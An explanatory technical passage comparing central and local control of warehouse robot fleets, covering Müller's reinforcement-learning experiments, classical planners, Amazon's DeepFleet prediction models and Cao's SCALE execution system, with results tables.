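Müller compared three ways of training robots on the same seven simulated layouts. In the central version (CTCE), one neural network saw the whole grid and chose every robot's move. In the CTDE version, all robots shared one network, but each robot saw only the five-by-five block of cells around it and knew its own position and goal. In the independent version, each robot had the same kind of local view but trained its own network. The robots had 100 steps to reach their goals.

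Four of the layouts were small conflict situations, such as a corridor with a side bay or a narrow passage. With PPO, the central version learned fastest on two of them, and the shared local network on the other two. At a four-way crossing, the central version failed in three of ten runs. With IMPALA, a different training algorithm, only the central version learned reliably on all four layouts.

The results changed on larger floors with four robots. The table shows the best PPO results from Müller's search over training settings. The highest possible reward is 6, and an average of 100 steps means the robots practically never finished.

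| Version | Warehouse: reward | Warehouse: steps | Production hall: reward | Production hall: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | −3.57 | 100 | −3.73 | 100 |
| Shared network, local view | 5.40 | 35 | −0.45 | 94 |
| Separate networks, local view | 2.28 | 76 | −2.59 | 100 |

The central network had all the information that the local ones had and more, so the problem was its training. Like Triple-BERT, the central ride-hailing controller, it gets fewer training records than a network that the agents share. Müller also used small networks and limited each search to four hours on a desktop computer. The comparison shows that local policies need much less training, but not what a larger central network could achieve.

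Müller then gave the shared local policies a memory, trained them further and compared them with two classical planners. Conflict-based search (CBS) plans each robot's path separately, looks for collisions and replans the paths of the robots involved. MA-A\* searches over all the robots' moves together. Both planners have full information. Müller describes MA-A\* as decentralised, but the algorithm he lists uses every robot's position. The table shows the percentage of 100 random four-robot tasks that each method solved. The planners had one minute per task.

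| Layout | CBS | MA-A\* | Local policy, PPO | Local policy, IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with through aisles | 83 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Warehouse with dead ends | 33 | 23 | 100 | 88 |
| Warehouse with diagonal aisles | 80 | 44 | 94 | 98 |
| Production hall | 77 | 34 | 97 | 93 |

The local policies did best where the robots had little room to avoid each other. When CBS found a plan, it was usually shorter, with a median of 18 steps in the warehouse with through aisles, compared with 22.5 for PPO. These medians cover only the tasks that each method solved, so they probably overstate CBS's advantage, because CBS may have failed on the hardest tasks.

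The planners failed because they computed too slowly, and faster planners exist. Cao (2026), in *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution*, notes that some recent methods can plan for tens of thousands of simplified robots within seconds. Central planning can therefore do more than Müller's test shows.

The local policies also had limits. Müller trained them with four robots and then added more. In the warehouse with through aisles, PPO kept a high success rate up to eight robots and failed completely beyond 17, while CBS failed completely beyond 13. Changing the layout reduced success more. A PPO policy trained only on the production hall solved 34% of tasks on average across the four layouts in the table, and one also trained on the diagonal aisles solved 58%. CBS, which needs no training, averaged 68% across its four results in the table.

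In a more realistic simulation of vehicles on single-lane tracks, many of the learned policies kept the vehicles still, which avoided the collision penalty but left the machines they were supposed to supply idle.

### How much of the floor a robot's model needs

DeepFleet uses real fleet data to study local and global information. Its four neural networks learn to predict how Amazon's robots will move, and they differ in how much of the floor they receive as input.

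| Model | What it takes in | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | The 30 nearest robots, 100 nearest floor markers and 100 nearest objects | 97 million | 5 million |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's recent history and a snapshot of the whole floor | 840 million | 700,000 |
| Image-floor | The last 60 seconds of the whole floor, as a series of images | 900 million | 3 million |
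| Graph-floor | The last 4 seconds of the whole floor, as a network of connected locations | 13 million | 2 million |

Amazon's researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors left out of training. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds, and the researchers compared the predicted and real movements, as well as the predicted and real share of time that robots lost because other robots were in the way.

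| Model | Position error (metres) | Error in loading and unloading times | Error in congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 8.7 | 14.9 | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 16.1 | 6.5 | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 25.0 | 48.3 | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 10.8 | 21.4 | 14.2% |

If robots really lost 20% of their time to congestion, a prediction with a 3.4% error would be 19.3% or 20.7%, and one with a 186.6% error would be about 57%.

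The robot-centric model, which receives only a robot's surroundings, was best on most measures, though the robot-floor model predicted loading and unloading times better. The graph-floor model, which receives the whole floor but passes information between neighbouring locations, also did well for its size. Amazon's researchers conclude that giving every robot the complete floor uses a network's parameters inefficiently. They also warn that the models are hard to compare directly because they differ in size, and the robot-centric model had about seven times as much training data as the robot-floor model.

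These results are about predicting robots' movements. The robots in the data were carrying out tasks from a central coordinator, and the models receive each robot's goal as an input. Once a robot has a goal, its next few moves depend mostly on what is nearby. This does not mean that robots with only local information could choose good goals or avoid a jam on the other side of the building.

The robot-centric model also needs a shared rule to produce a consistent forecast. It predicts every robot's action separately, and a simulator then processes the robots one at a time. Each robot reserves the locations it needs, and waits if another robot has already reserved one of them. This rule prevents collisions but not deadlocks. In the corridor, A and B would each wait for the other's cell.

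Amazon said in 2025 that DeepFleet would cut its fleet's travel time by 10%. The DeepFleet paper does not test this claim and presents uses such as congestion forecasting and adaptive routing as the next stage.

### People, breakdowns and late messages

Even on a mapped floor, the controller's information has gaps. A person who walks into an aisle, or a package that falls off a robot, is part of the state but missing from the controller's records until a sensor detects it. Robots also break down, and the radio link can drop out. Cao also mentions tracking errors and unpredictable waits caused by people or other companies' equipment. In the basic path-finding problem every robot moves exactly on schedule, but in practice a robot that is a few seconds late may still be in a cell that another robot is about to enter.

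Cao's system, SCALE, deals with delays by fixing the order of movements instead of their times. In the corridor, A could leave the bay only after B had finished moving out of cell 2. If B stopped for 20 seconds to let a person pass, A would wait 20 seconds longer and the robots would not collide. Cao proves that a valid plan executed in this way cannot cause a collision or a deadlock. If B broke down, however, A would have to wait until someone moved B. On a more open floor, SCALE can adjust the order to reduce unnecessary waiting.

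SCALE also keeps robots moving while the planner computes. It releases only a short stretch of path to each robot, and the next plan starts where that stretch ends. If planning took two seconds, a robot with five seconds of released path would not have to stop. Cao writes that planning time therefore has a negligible effect on the robots' movement. To save time, SCALE plans jointly only for groups of robots whose paths could block one another, and separately for the rest. Cao reports a throughput gain of more than 30% from simulations and real deployments. He tested the system in a working warehouse for three days, which is a short time for rare failures to appear.

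A central planner cannot react fast enough to prevent every collision. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers three metres during a two-second radio gap. Usually, therefore, the planner assigns goals and routes, and each robot uses its own sensors to stop or steer around anything in its way. Stopping is safer for a warehouse robot than for a driverless car in a junction, but it can still cause a jam. If a person blocks an aisle for a minute and a robot enters it every five seconds, 12 robots will queue unless the planner is told about the obstacle and reroutes them.

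Workers may also start changing the robots' tasks directly. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts. If a worker can give such a robot a new destination, the planner needs to receive that change too, or it will plan around the wrong goal.

Some researchers reverse the usual division by having robots follow local avoidance rules or a learned local policy most of the time. When a group has stood still for a while, a central solver plans a short way out for those robots, and then local control resumes. This needs far less communication than continuous central planning, but the solver can't prevent jams. For example, two robots may enter a long corridor from opposite ends before either can detect the other, and one then has to back out.
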